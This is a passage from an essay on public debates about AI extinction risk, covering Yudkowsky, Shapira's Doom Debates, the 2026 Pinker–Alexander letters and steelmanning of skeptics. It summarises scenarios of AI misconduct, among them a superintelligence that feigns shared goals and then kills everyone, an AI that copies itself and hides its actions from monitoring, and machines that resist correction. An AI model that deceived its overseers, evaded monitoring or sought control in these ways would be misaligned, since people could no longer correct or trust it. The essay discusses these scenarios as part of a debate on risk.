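*Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, by a listener who expects AI to kill everyone, describes an hour of frustration before Wolfram began to ask relevant questions. Wolfram came to accept that training would probably give an AI at least one goal its makers did not intend. He then asked whether a goal picked at random from all possible goals would usually be lethal to people. Yudkowsky thinks it would, because a capable enough machine pursuing almost any goal would take whatever people need. Wolfram did not share that intuition. He compared possible goals to possible mollusk shells, each of which finds some place in its environment, and told Yudkowsky to firm up his rough calculations. This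 exasperated the listener, because Yudkowsky had spent hours trying to give Wolfram that intuition. But Wolfram's request was fair, because an argument that persuades only people who already share an intuition gives everyone else little reason to worry.

New Savanna's *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024) was kinder, saying that the two worked hard to understand each other and succeeded by the fourth hour. Near the end, Wolfram said he could not process much of the discussion in real time. The maker of the Accursed Farms videos, a skeptic, had a similar problem when he debated Yudkowsky. Afterwards, in Accursed Farms' *Discussion / debate with AI expert Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he wrote that he wasn't good at thinking on the fly and set out points that had got lost. He traced their whole disagreement to Yudkowsky's expectation that increasingly refined AI would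 become actually intelligent, which he did not share. He stated the crux more clearly there than Hotz or Wolfram did while talking.

### Tegmark and Ball on a ban

Liron Shapira, a long-time reader of Yudkowsky who puts his p(doom) at 50%, hosts Doom Debates, a podcast about the doom thesis. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, published on 21 November 2025, he asked his guests whether governments should ban superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence will very likely arrive within 20 years.

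Ball first objected that a law would have to define superintelligence. Any definition broad enough to cover the dangerous systems would also cover beneficial ones, such as an AI that solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and outdid every lawyer and programmer. Tegmark answered that the law need not mention superintelligence. The government could instead require companies to show independent experts that a system's harms were acceptably small, as drug makers must do before they sell a medicine. Ball observed that Tegmark was now proposing a licensing regime rather than a ban. This shifted the argument, though strict enough licensing requirements would also keep superintelligence off the market.

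Ball preferred to let courts deal with harm after it happens and to base standards on experience. When he said that a company whose AI caused deaths would be liable, Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded that liability does not help in that case and works badly for any disaster whose cost exceeds a company's wealth. Tegmark conceded that learning from accidents had worked well for cars and still suits most AI, but he repeated his point from Toronto that it fails for the most powerful technology.

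Ball said the crux was whether some group of people should have to approve such a system before a company may build it. He expected the government to handle approvals badly and established industries to use the rules to block technology that threatened them. Someone could share Tegmark's estimate of the danger and still have this fear. Shapira suggested another crux, what each man thought was most likely to happen. Ball had said he gave Tegmark's dangers a lower probability and doubted that the companies would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the government. The two cruxes are connected because someone who thinks extinction is likely will accept a clumsier regulator to prevent it.

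Ball also debated Daniel Kokotajlo in an experimental format. In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree had them debate in the usual way, then make the best case for each other's view and attack their own.

### How Doom Debates works, and the LessOnline session

On most episodes Shapira debates the guest himself. He asks where the guest gets off the "Doom Train", his name for the series of claims that lead to a high p(doom). Shapira, in *Rationalist Podcasts Unite!*, listed the main stops:

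- Superintelligence will not arrive any time soon.
- There is little room for intelligence above the human level.
- Very smart machines will turn out to be moral.
- They will have no need to seek power.
- People will manage to align them, that is, make them do what people want.

Anyone who accepts even one of these has a reason to reject the doom thesis. The method is good at locating a disagreement but leaves little time to argue about it. Shapira said he may need two hours to pin down a guest's position, and then he explains why he disagrees and the episode ends. *Robin Hanson AI x-risk debate highlights and analysis* acknowledges that some viewers found Shapira's 2024 debate with the economist Robin Hanson more like an interview. When Eneasz Brodski interviewed Shapira, he suggested focusing on each guest's one or two biggest objections, and Shapira thought this was a good point.

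Shapira also said that guests hardly ever change their estimates. He could name only one who had, and that guest raised his estimate by five percentage points. After talking with the researcher David Duvenaud, Shapira himself began to take more seriously the danger that people will gradually lose economic power to AI, which gave him another reason for alarm.

On 6 June 2026, Shapira debated audience members at LessOnline, a rationalist conference in Berkeley that his show sponsored. He defended three claims for up to 15 minutes each, and people came up one at a time to challenge them (transcript in Shapira, 2026). When half the audience had raised flags, his producer called the next person. Nine people took ten turns in about 37 minutes, so the average turn lasted less than four minutes, much less time than a speaker had at the Munk Debate.

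Shapira's first claim was that "godlike" AI is coming soon. One challenger argued that training it might take more electricity than the world has and did not expect it before 2032. Shapira accepted that date but said that 2032, and even 2050, counted as soon, a definition so loose that he could hardly lose the argument. His second claim was that people will not align the first superintelligences. A challenger named Slava said that future AI would work in teams whose messages other machines could monitor. Shapira agreed that such teams would be open to inspection, but he feared a system that copied itself and hid what it was doing.

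Shapira had the most trouble defending his third claim, that even if each superintelligence obeyed its owner, competition between the owners would kill everyone. A challenger named William replied that the first aligned superintelligence would lead its rivals by a month or more and could use that time to stop them from becoming dangerous. Shapira agreed that this could happen and that he expected AI to improve very fast once it passed a certain threshold, but he said his claim assumed several competing powers. Another challenger, Marius, returned to the point and told Shapira that he could not assume what made his case easier.

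The objection is easier to see with some arithmetic. Suppose that someone builds superintelligence and that it kills everyone if it is not aligned. Let *m* be the chance that it is not aligned, *k* the chance that several powers compete if it is, and *d* the chance that their competition kills everyone. Then

p(doom) = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *k* × *d*.

Shapira was treating *k* as 1. If *m* is 50% and *d* is 80%, for example, p(doom) is 90% when *k* is 1 but 60% when *k* is 25%. Marius asked whether a single winner wasn't more likely, and Shapira said, "I haven't thought about it. I could go either way." The objection doesn't affect the second claim, so p(doom) stays high for anyone who thinks alignment will probably fail. But it exposed a gap in his argument he had not considered, and he published the recording.

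The session is more relevant to the cult charge than the Munk Debate because people at a rationalist conference publicly disputed an advocate's reasoning. One of them, Peter Clarke, later questioned Shapira on his own podcast (Shapira, 2026, *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*). But these critics were mostly insiders who knew the community's vocabulary and accepted many of its premises.

### Who gets invited

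After the Wolfram episode, one LessWrong reader asked whether Yudkowsky had ever debated a well-prepared optimist. Others halfheartedly suggested Hotz and the streamer Destiny. Who gets to argue with him has also depended on who is willing to pay. In *Who paid 10000 to debate Yudkowsky*, Shapira (2026) discussed a challenger who had paid $10,000. A week later, Shapira (2026) identified the opponent only as an anonymous AI director.

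Some better-prepared critics have appeared on Doom Debates. In March 2026, Shapira (2026) published a recording of his 2023 debate with Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much more optimistic about alignment than Shapira is. In May he debated Ben Goertzel, who wants to build AGI faster. The notes to *Dr Ben Goertzel vs Liron Shapira* show that in 2010 Goertzel published an essay against the "scary idea" of Yudkowsky's institute.

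Critics who see talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms appear much less often. In 2023, Coleman Hughes hosted a roundtable with Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Marcus thought extinction unlikely but worried about lesser catastrophes, while Aaronson was unsure what AI would do. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson guessed that Hughes had looked for people who disagreed widely but all accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong and that discussing this was not merely a "distraction". If so, Hughes deliberately excluded these critics.

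Shapira's guests in February and March 2026 included the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who expects AI to put people out of work but not to kill them. That is closer to a concern with present harms, though it is still mostly a forecast. Of the skeptics in the better-known exchanges, Mitchell comes closest to that concern, having raised bias and disinformation in Toronto. Hosts seldom publish their invitations, so it is unclear whether they overlooked critics focused on present harms or whether those critics declined. The questions may also put these critics off, since none of the stops Shapira listed on his Doom Train fits someone who thinks the extinction debate takes attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

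## What does it mean when someone refuses to debate?

On 20 September 2026, Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker on the social network X to a public debate about AI. Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. Alexander said Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position against someone who would push back. He offered to meet "anywhere, anytime", with money staked on the result.

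Those who make the cult charge see avoiding able critics as a bad sign, but here an advocate asked for a debate and Pinker, a leading skeptic, declined. His refusal doesn't show that he was closed-minded, because people refuse debates for many reasons, and Alexander accepted Pinker's main one.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

Pinker (2026) declined the challenge in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in the online magazine Quillette on 26 September. He compared the challenge to a duel and chose to "delope", or end the fight by firing into the ground. He called formal debates with an audience vote "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". Alexander had called him a veteran of dozens of debates, but Pinker said he had done only one of this kind, a 2015 Munk Debate in which he and the science writer Matt Ridley argued that humanity's best days lie ahead. They won, and Pinker recalled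 that one opponent, Malcolm Gladwell, had opened by calling his hair effeminate. Pinker also apologised for any offence he had given and set out four arguments about AI.

Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that in-person debates are "confrontational and bad for truth-seeking" and said he had not proposed one to seek truth. He said he was angry, and he thought Pinker's public writing about AI had been dishonorable. He joked that he had suggested a debate because California forbids duels, and he admitted that he would have enjoyed reading Pinker's words back to him on a stage and watching him "squirm". On the day of the challenge, he had written on X that he didn't consider debating a rationalist value and had never debated in public. His challenge is therefore poor evidence that he wanted to test his own beliefs.

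Pinker's rejoinder came on 23 November and takes 52 minutes to read, by Quillette's estimate. Four days later, Shermer (2026) interviewed him about the same subject in a podcast episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, that listed no other guest. Pinker was plainly willing to argue his case in public, but not in the contest Alexander had proposed.

Part of the quarrel was about manners. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that advocates fear AI only because they are male and that nobody should trust people with "unconventional lifestyles". Pinker answered that he had criticised ideas and never Alexander himself. His own words suggest that he did not always limit his criticism to ideas. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a comment by Pinker that people worried about AI shared "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)"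 with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities. The habit was piling one doubtful assumption on another, which is fair to criticise, but by mentioning membership he encouraged readers to judge the argument by who makes it.

### Testing Pinker's case against the format

Pinker complained that staged debates reduce a complex issue to two sides, favor "zingers and gotchas", and bring out people's urge to dominate, and that the choice of audience biases the result.

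The 2023 Munk Debate supports Pinker's complaint about two sides, because its motion named no threshold. A debate between Pinker and Alexander could easily have had the same fault. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 3% might think Alexander far too gloomy and Pinker far too dismissive, and would have had no side to vote for. But organisers could fix this by writing a number into the motion, or by dropping the motion and the vote. Pinker had already argued with Russell on a 2020 podcast that had neither. His complaint is a reason to change the format, and he could have proposed a recorded conversation instead.

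Pinker was right that a live audience rewards quips, but readers do too. One of the most memorable lines in the written exchange is his description of numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points". Robbins (2026) gave him a point for it in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire in the novelist's voice. It's also unclear how much quips persuade anyone. *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, a study of online replies to people who reject scientific findings, warned that answering with memes may be counterproductive. A meme is not the same as a quip on a stage, but the study gives some reason to doubt that the funniest reply is the most convincing.

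Writing has a clearer advantage when it comes to gotchas, because the opponent and every reader can check an old quotation that a debater on stage would have no chance to look up. Alexander used this well when he listed predictions Pinker had made about AI since 2019. The list was a gotcha in the ordinary sense, but it was also among the most useful parts of the exchange, because readers could compare the predictions with what had happened.

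Alexander's confession that he wanted to see Pinker squirm strongly supports Pinker's point about dominance. Aggression in a debate could do harm in two ways. The audience might mistake it for strength, and the debaters might find it humiliating to concede anything. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports that a hostile tone hardly changed how well replies on social media worked. This counts mildly against Pinker on the first harm, though people reading a thread may react differently from a crowd in a hall. The study did not measure the second harm, and exchanging letters does not remove it, since Alexander announced in his letter that he would move on to "directly impugning your honor" once he had dealt with the arguments.

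The complaint about the audience is the best supported of the four. In Toronto, for instance, the result depended on who answered an email. But the letters had an even more selective audience. Pinker published in a magazine that had printed his side, and Alexander on his own blog. Each letter linked to the other, but a reader could stop after one, whereas people who sit through a debate at least hear both speakers.

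Pinker also objected to the bet. He liked bets as a test of belief, but he thought people should make them on "verifiable predictions, not audience persuasion". He was right, since a bet on a vote rewards whoever persuades the crowd or fills it with friends. But he did not mention that no one can collect on a bet that humanity will die out. Advocates and skeptics can therefore bet only on earlier steps, such as what the next generation of models will be able to do, and Pinker has done badly on those predictions.

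### What they argued about in writing

Pinker first argued that advocates treat intelligence as a single quantity and extrapolate from animals through people to a superintelligence that knows everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and it cannot know more about the world than observation and experiment have taught it, however well it reasons.

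Alexander replied that he needed only the much simpler claim that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. He then turned to Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 the two had a long email discussion with several others about whether language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling (2022)* describes Pinker as one of those more impressed by GPT-3's blunders than by its abilities. The psychologist Gary Marcus had found that such models could not say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds one. Alexander expected later versions to get this right and Pinker guessed they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that a model couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and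 the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. By October 2026, Alexander could answer that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

These failures count against Pinker's forecasts more than his theory, because a mechanism that is good at only some problems can still get better at many. But he used the theory to explain why progress would be limited, and those explanations have repeatedly been wrong.

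Alexander's own inference also has a gap. A quantity can keep increasing without ever passing a given level, as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on rises forever without reaching 1. Alexander accepted that progress would eventually level off, but he answered that nobody has a compelling reason to put the limit at human ability, or anywhere else in particular. That is a sound reply to someone who is sure that machines will stop short of us. But it doesn't establish how far they will surpass us, and the doom thesis is true only if they surpass us by enough for people to lose control.

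Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the common factor *g*. Alexander cited studies that found something similar in rats, primates and other animals. Among AI models, he said, the best translators are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. The comparison between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because newer models are usually larger and have learned from more material of every kind. Their skills would rise together even if each depended on a separate mechanism. But Alexander's argument doesn't require a single mechanism, because people face much the same danger if all the abilities that matter improve together.

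None of this answers Pinker's point about experiments. Even a machine that reasons better than any biologist would have to test a new drug, or get somebody to test it, to find out whether it worked. The need for testing could slow a superintelligence down and give people more time to notice what it was doing, but it would not stop a machine that could run experiments itself.

Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, discussed "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 that Alexander helped write. In one of its two endings, a superintelligence pretends to share human goals, cures most diseases and then kills everyone with biological weapons. Pinker observed that 2027, which the forecasters had called their most likely year, was about six weeks away. They meant the most likely year for AI to overtake people, but a reader could easily think they meant extinction, which the passage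 Pinker quotes puts in mid-2030. The forecast also had a wide margin, which Pinker acknowledged by adding that their median dates were later.

Pinker also noted that Alexander had put the chance of extinction at one in five in one post and one in three in another. He is right that such numbers are imprecise. They still say something, because most precautions worth taking against a danger of 20% are also worth taking at 33%, and someone who calls the danger negligible is making an estimate as well. Pinker's old criticism of long chains of assumptions can help here. Suppose that doom requires five steps and that each has a chance *p* of happening if the earlier ones have happened. Then

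p(doom) = *p*⁵.

If *p* is 80%, the result is 33%, close to Alexander's higher figure, and if *p* is 50%, the result is 3%. As Pinker says, a long chain should make anyone less confident of the conclusion, but how much less depends on how likely each step is.

The letters also discussed whether people would keep control of AI. According to Robbins, Pinker was reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expected people to hand over control voluntarily. Pinker and Russell had left a similar question open in 2020, whether people would avoid building a dangerous machine without being warned. Pinker and Alexander also disagreed about whether AI can suffer, which matters in itself but has little to do with whether it will kill anyone. Robbins reports that both men agreed that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it without banning it. But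 Alexander's opposition to a ban seems to depend on the success of alignment research. If that fails, he favors a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours.

The letters were better than a stage debate for checking facts. A listener in a hall could not have opened "AI 2027" to check its scenario for 2030, or looked up what Pinker guessed in 2022. The letters also gave each man time to deal with a difficult argument, which Wolfram and the maker of Accursed Farms both lacked when they debated Yudkowsky aloud.

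Letters made it harder to keep to the point. Pinker took seven weeks to answer Alexander's letter, and each writer could choose which points to answer and add new ones. In a live debate, a moderator or Alexander himself could have asked Pinker within a minute what an AI would have to do before he would call it more intelligent than people in the sense that matters. Robbins, who jokingly scored the exchange as a win for Pinker by two and a half points to one, complained that the public "has little idea what the quarrel is about". Miessler made a similar complaint about the debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky, and neither exchange isolated a crux despite its length.

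Private letters may change minds more readily than public debates. In *Pinker on alignment and intelligence*, Hanania published emails in which he and Pinker discussed *g* and the control of AI. The two knew each other, and neither had to win in front of a crowd. Hanania said that these conversations, along with an interview with Robin Hanson, had shifted his views "quite a bit". This is a modest success, because he was already leaning toward the skeptics and had written an article on the diminishing returns to intelligence.

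### Other reasons for saying no

Pinker's letter is unusual because few people who refuse a debate publish their reasons. Advocates also have reasons to decline. Alexander's view that debates are bad for truth-seeking would have justified his refusal just as well if Pinker had challenged him, and he had stayed out of public debates until he challenged Pinker. A fee like the $10,000 that one challenger paid to debate Yudkowsky excludes nearly everyone, including people with good arguments and little money, although it also protects the time of someone who receives many challenges.

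Another reason for refusing is that the critic has not done the reading. An admirer of Pinker's books, commenting on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, was "surprised and saddened" that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing that he knew its core concepts. These included instrumental convergence, the advocates' argument that almost any goal gives a machine reason to protect itself, and corrigibility, a machine's willingness to let people correct it or turn it off. Another commenter wondered whether the community had produced any good introduction that Pinker was likely to have seen.

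The complaint is only partly fair. Pinker already knew the claim about self-protection, because he had used his example of the bee to reject it in his conversation with Russell two years earlier. Advocates who assume that a critic has not understood them can miss the times when he has understood and is unconvinced. If they refused to debate every critic on this ground, they would be as closed-minded as people who call them a cult say they are. Pinker's readers on the forum did not go that far, and only wanted him to read more.

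The best-known argument for refusing is that a debate makes a weak view look respectable. Biologists have long made this argument about creationists, who reject evolution. Richard Dawkins followed fellow biologist Stephen Jay Gould's advice not to debate them, on the ground that they gain the respectability they want just by appearing beside a scientist, even if they lose. The audience sees two people with equal time and may conclude that the evidence is equally divided, a mistake called false balance.

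Both sides could use this argument about AI. A skeptic could say that each debate on extinction makes a speculation look like one of two serious positions. Mitchell's comparison with baseless calls to halt vaccines suggests this view, though she took part in two debates. An advocate could say that a debate makes an urgent warning look like a matter of taste. But anyone who uses the argument must already know which view is weak. Biologists can show this with an enormous body of evidence and near-unanimous agreement among themselves, while a movement that decides for itself which critics are not worth answering has no such check.

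### What happens to an audience when one side stays away

Refusing also does harm if the other side speaks anyway. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) measured this harm in six experiments. According to *News & Views*, a vaccine newsletter from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, participants heard or read a discussion in the form of a radio show. In most of the experiments a speaker argued against vaccination, and one used climate change to test whether the results held for another subject. Schmid and Betsch varied whether an advocate for science replied and what kind of reply they gave. They compared participants' attitudes and their intention to act, such as by getting vaccinated, before and after the discussion.

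Some replies, which the researchers called topic rebuttals, gave the facts about the subject. Others, which they called technique rebuttals, exposed how the speaker misled people. *A call for immediate action to increase COVID-19 vaccination uptake* gives an example of each. If someone says that vaccines should be 100% safe, a topic rebuttal describes how safe they are, while a technique rebuttal points out that no medical product could meet that standard.

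When Schmid and Betsch combined the six experiments, they found that audiences moved furthest from the scientific position when no advocate replied. Both kinds of reply reduced the damage, and using both was no better than using one. They found no sign that replying backfired, even among American conservatives, for whom they had thought it might. Scientific American reported that the replies helped most among people already inclined toward antiscience beliefs.

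The replies reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. Singal, in a digest for the British Psychological Society, advised readers to "temper their expectations" and quoted the researchers' description of public debate as "only one building block" in fighting misinformation. Schmid and Betsch also made an exception to their advice for cases where an advocate's refusal would lead the organisers to cancel the event. Refusing is then better, they argued, because the audience never hears the misinformation.

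Some simple algebra shows how the two pieces of advice fit together. Let *L* be the damage that a denier does when nobody answers, *R* the part of it that a reply prevents, and *q* the chance that the event goes ahead without the advocate. Attending leaves damage of *L* − *R*. Refusing leaves *q* × *L* on average. Attending is better when

*R*/*L* > 1 − *q*.

If a reply prevents 40% of the damage, the advocate should attend only if the event has more than a 60% chance of going ahead anyway. So it is worth joining a talk show that will otherwise book someone else, but usually not a one-on-one debate that needs both parties. Pinker's refusal prevented a debate of that kind. His solo appearance on Shermer's podcast is closer to the talk show, because it went ahead with no advocate present to answer any mistakes he made.

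But the experiments apply only partly to AI. Schmid and Betsch could identify the denier, and say which change in the audience counted as harm, because the evidence on vaccines and climate is overwhelming. On extinction from AI, each side would call the other the denier. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That makes it hard to treat the warning as a fringe view, but it isn't a consensus either, since a large minority gave a lower chance.

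The division among experts also makes technique rebuttals risky. The usual signs of science denial include conspiracy theories and impossible expectations. An advocate could call the claim that the alarm is a "psy op" a conspiracy theory. A skeptic could find an impossible expectation in Tegmark's closing statement in Toronto, where he said any chance of catastrophe above zero was enough for a vote. Each would have a point about that argument, but neither would have shown that the other side's conclusion was false.

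A similar problem arises with remedies for false balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* examined two: warning an audience that equal time does not mean equal evidence, and inviting more speakers from the side with the evidence. The paper notes that earlier research found warnings more effective with people who care strongly about an issue, but also more likely to backfire with them. The organiser of a vaccine debate knows which side should have more seats, but in an AI debate that would depend on the wording of the motion. The survey would justify a nearly even split, with a few more seats for the advocates, if the motion put the risk at 10% or more, but not if it stated Yudkowsky's view that doom is nearly certain.

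Finally, the researchers wrote both sides' lines in advance, so their advocate never forgot a statistic, lost his temper or got stuck on the meaning of "want". The experiments therefore measure how a competent reply affects an audience. They don't show whether a live debate between Pinker and Alexander would have produced one.

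## How fairly do advocates state the skeptics' case?

Pinker was unwilling to debate, but an advocate can still describe a skeptic's view, and the skeptic can then say whether the description is accurate. This gives outsiders another way to check the cult charge, because people who listen only to one another would probably misstate their critics' views in ways the critics could easily point out.

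### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

Steelmanning means answering the strongest version of an opposing view, even if the opponent never put it that way. The word is a play on "strawmanning", which means answering a weaker version. The idea is older than the word, and Zack M. Davis (2024), in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, quotes a 2008 remark by Steven Kaas that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want the truth fix them.

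A person passes an ideological Turing test by stating an opposing view so well that its holders would take the speaker for one of their own. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in June 2011 on the economics site Econlib. The economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but not the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians. If the readers could only guess, about one in six would pick the impostor, so a vote share near 17% would be a pass.

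Another libertarian tried a simpler version within days. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reported that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He pointed out that it wasn't a true test, because they knew he was a libertarian and were on their guard. Nobody seems to have run a blind test on AI risk either. A looser standard is whether skeptics accept an advocate's description of their view.

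People who steelman a view decide for themselves what its strongest version is, and they may replace the opponent's argument with one they prefer. In Caplan's test, the opponents judge whether someone can pass for one of them. A closed group could steelman its critics for years without meeting one, but it would need them to judge Caplan's test. An accurate description of the critics' view is therefore better evidence against the cult charge than an impressive steelman.

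In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Rob Bensinger (2022) objects to steelmanning for a related reason. He argues that what someone believes is a question of fact, and that replacing a mistaken belief with a better one makes both the mistake and the person harder to understand. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, who complained that steelman versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Bensinger still thinks steelmanning is useful for coming up with new ideas.

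Davis thinks this is backwards. Repairing a critic's faulty argument can expose a real weakness in one's own view, and critics might never get to point out a flaw if they had to pass a Turing test first. That is also a reason not to require Pinker to master the movement's vocabulary before anyone answers him. In a later comment, Davis complained that the community had praised repairing arguments in 2008 but condemned it by 2017 on the authority of Yudkowsky and Karnofsky. Such deference would support the cult charge, but the passages Bensinger quotes also give reasons. Another commenter sensibly suggested using steelmanning for positions and the Turing test for people.

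### Three versions of LeCun's claim

LeCun's claim in Toronto that AI will stay under human control shows how the methods differ. A weak version would be that nobody is stupid enough to build a dangerous machine, which anyone could refute by naming one reckless company. This version has some basis, since Russell recalled LeCun saying something like it, but it leaves out nearly all of LeCun's reasons.

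An advocate trying to state the skeptics' case at its strongest might start from what customers want. A machine that pursued one outcome by every available means would cause trouble for its owners long before it threatened humanity. Companies would therefore sell machines that do a job predictably and have no strong drive toward any outcome, and such machines would have little reason to seize power. Many advocates would find this argument hard to answer. But it isn't LeCun's argument, because he wants machines that act only to meet objectives and constraints their designers have built in. Refuting it would not show whether his design would work.

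LeCun would probably accept a summary closer to this one. A new kind of AI will replace today's unsafe language models, and engineers will build objectives and safety constraints into it. They will have time to check each version before they build a smarter one, and if they can't make it safe, they won't build it. The new AI will also lack the drive to dominate that evolution gave some animals.

All of this comes from what LeCun told Griffiths, though only LeCun could say whether it passes. It is easier to attack than the steelman because nobody had tested the design, but critics would be attacking something he believes.

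### Two advocates on the Munk Debate

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years above 10%. Five days after the Munk Debate, he published a post that he hoped skeptics would find interesting too. He listed five ways in which the speakers had talked past each other:

- They disagreed about whether to count future safety work. An outside observer can say that fires rarely spread through cities, because fire departments stop them, but a fire chief has to treat the danger as serious. LeCun argued like the observer, and Bengio and Tegmark like the chief.
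- They argued about how soon dangerous AI would come and whether language models would lead to it, although the motion mentioned neither.
- They chose arguments partly for the mood these conveyed.
- They slid from whether the risk exists to what governments should do about it.
- Mitchell changed the subject to which problems deserve attention.

Byrnes criticized both sides. On timing, he criticized his own side most, especially Bengio, who he thought had nearly conceded that AI more than 20 years away was no cause for concern.

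Byrnes then looked for the belief that each skeptic's position most depended on. For LeCun, he thought it was the belief that he knew, at least in outline, how to build an obedient human-level AI. Byrnes expected LeCun's design to produce machines that pursued their own interests. If he could persuade LeCun of this, LeCun's argument that good people could use obedient AI to stop criminals would also fail, because nobody would know how to build it. This account of LeCun's view is close to one he would accept, and Byrnes's objection gives him a specific technical claim to answer.

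Byrnes listed four things he would try to convince Mitchell of. One was that a machine can understand what people value without caring about it, as some human sociopaths do. This was a real disagreement between them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2024 interview in which Mitchell said of a superintelligent system, "I don't believe that it wouldn't care about our values". Her claim was about what such a machine would care about, as well as what it would understand.

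Byrnes was less fair to Mitchell's complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He replied that by this logic climate change distracts from obesity, and obesity from something else. When a reader objected that people do have to set priorities, Byrnes answered that he didn't think Mitchell was trying in good faith to compare causes. He later suggested that such arguments were partly a competition for status between groups, hidden by rationalizations, which Mitchell would hardly recognise as her reason.

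Karl von Wendt stated the skeptics' case less fairly in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, though he called his summary "heavily biased". He wrote that the advocates drew on two decades of research while the skeptics "merely offer heuristics", such as that people have always feared new technology. He reduced LeCun's view to roughly the weak version above and wondered whether LeCun's optimism was sincere or came from his job at Meta. He also thought neither skeptic seemed very familiar with standard topics such as the orthogonality thesis. He was wrong about Mitchell, who had discussed such ideas in a magazine article, as Byrnes pointed out.

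Von Wendt's table of the four speakers' positions is fairer, because it shows that LeCun expected superhuman AI and Mitchell did not. But it lists Mitchell's view of existential risk from misuse as a plain "no" and omits that misuse was the one scenario she found plausible.

The reader who called the forum an echo chamber listed some arguments that von Wendt had passed over, including that AI might help prevent other catastrophes and that LeCun had made a bold, testable prediction about language models. Von Wendt answered several of them and asked which of Mitchell's arguments he had missed. The critic's later comments now read only "canceled", so readers can no longer see most of what von Wendt was answering.

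Another commenter accepted the orthogonality thesis but called it very weak evidence of danger, because it shows that an intelligent machine could have terrible goals, not that engineers are likely to build one. Von Wendt agreed that the thesis alone doesn't establish how large the risk is, and said it only rebuts the claim that intelligence by itself makes a machine kind. In this exchange he stated the limits of his own argument more fairly than he had stated his opponents' views.

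### Finding holes without asking the critics

Some advocates have looked for weaknesses in their own case. Katja Grace, who works at the research project AI Impacts, divided the case into three steps in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022): superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and machines with bad goals will probably take control of the future. She then listed gaps in each step.

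At the first step, she argued that "goal-directed" covers everything from a thermostat to a utility maximizer, which always does whatever best serves one consistent ranking of outcomes. Only machines near the far end of that range have a strong reason to control everything. If those machines are also hard to use without causing damage, buyers have a reason to want less extreme ones. The steelman of LeCun above draws on this argument.

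At the second step, Grace answered Russell better than Pinker did. Russell had argued that any list of human values will leave something out, and that a powerful machine will then sacrifice whatever is missing. Grace replied that people leave things out when they write a list from memory, just as a child drawing a face may forget the nose. Programs that learn from many pictures of faces almost never leave out the nose. Similarly, a machine that learned human values from examples might get them all slightly wrong rather than miss one completely.

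Russell's argument shows that a machine's values would differ from human values, but the danger depends on whether they differ by more than people can tolerate. Grace said nobody knew how close was close enough. She allowed for one serious exception, that training might produce a machine that only pretends to share human values, in which case the difference could be almost any size.

She objected to the whole argument on the grounds that it works equally well for corporations. They pursue goals that differ from most people's and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to end humanity. An advocate could answer that corporations are made of people who can restrain them, but the argument would then need to include that difference.

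For each gap, Grace described what the world might look like if that gap mattered. In one such world, customers mostly want systems that turn one thing into another, such as a description into a picture, and want few that try to bring about an outcome. As a forecast, this looks poor so far, because companies now sell agents that work toward an assigned goal for hours. But such agents need not be anything like utility maximizers, so her distinction between the two still matters.

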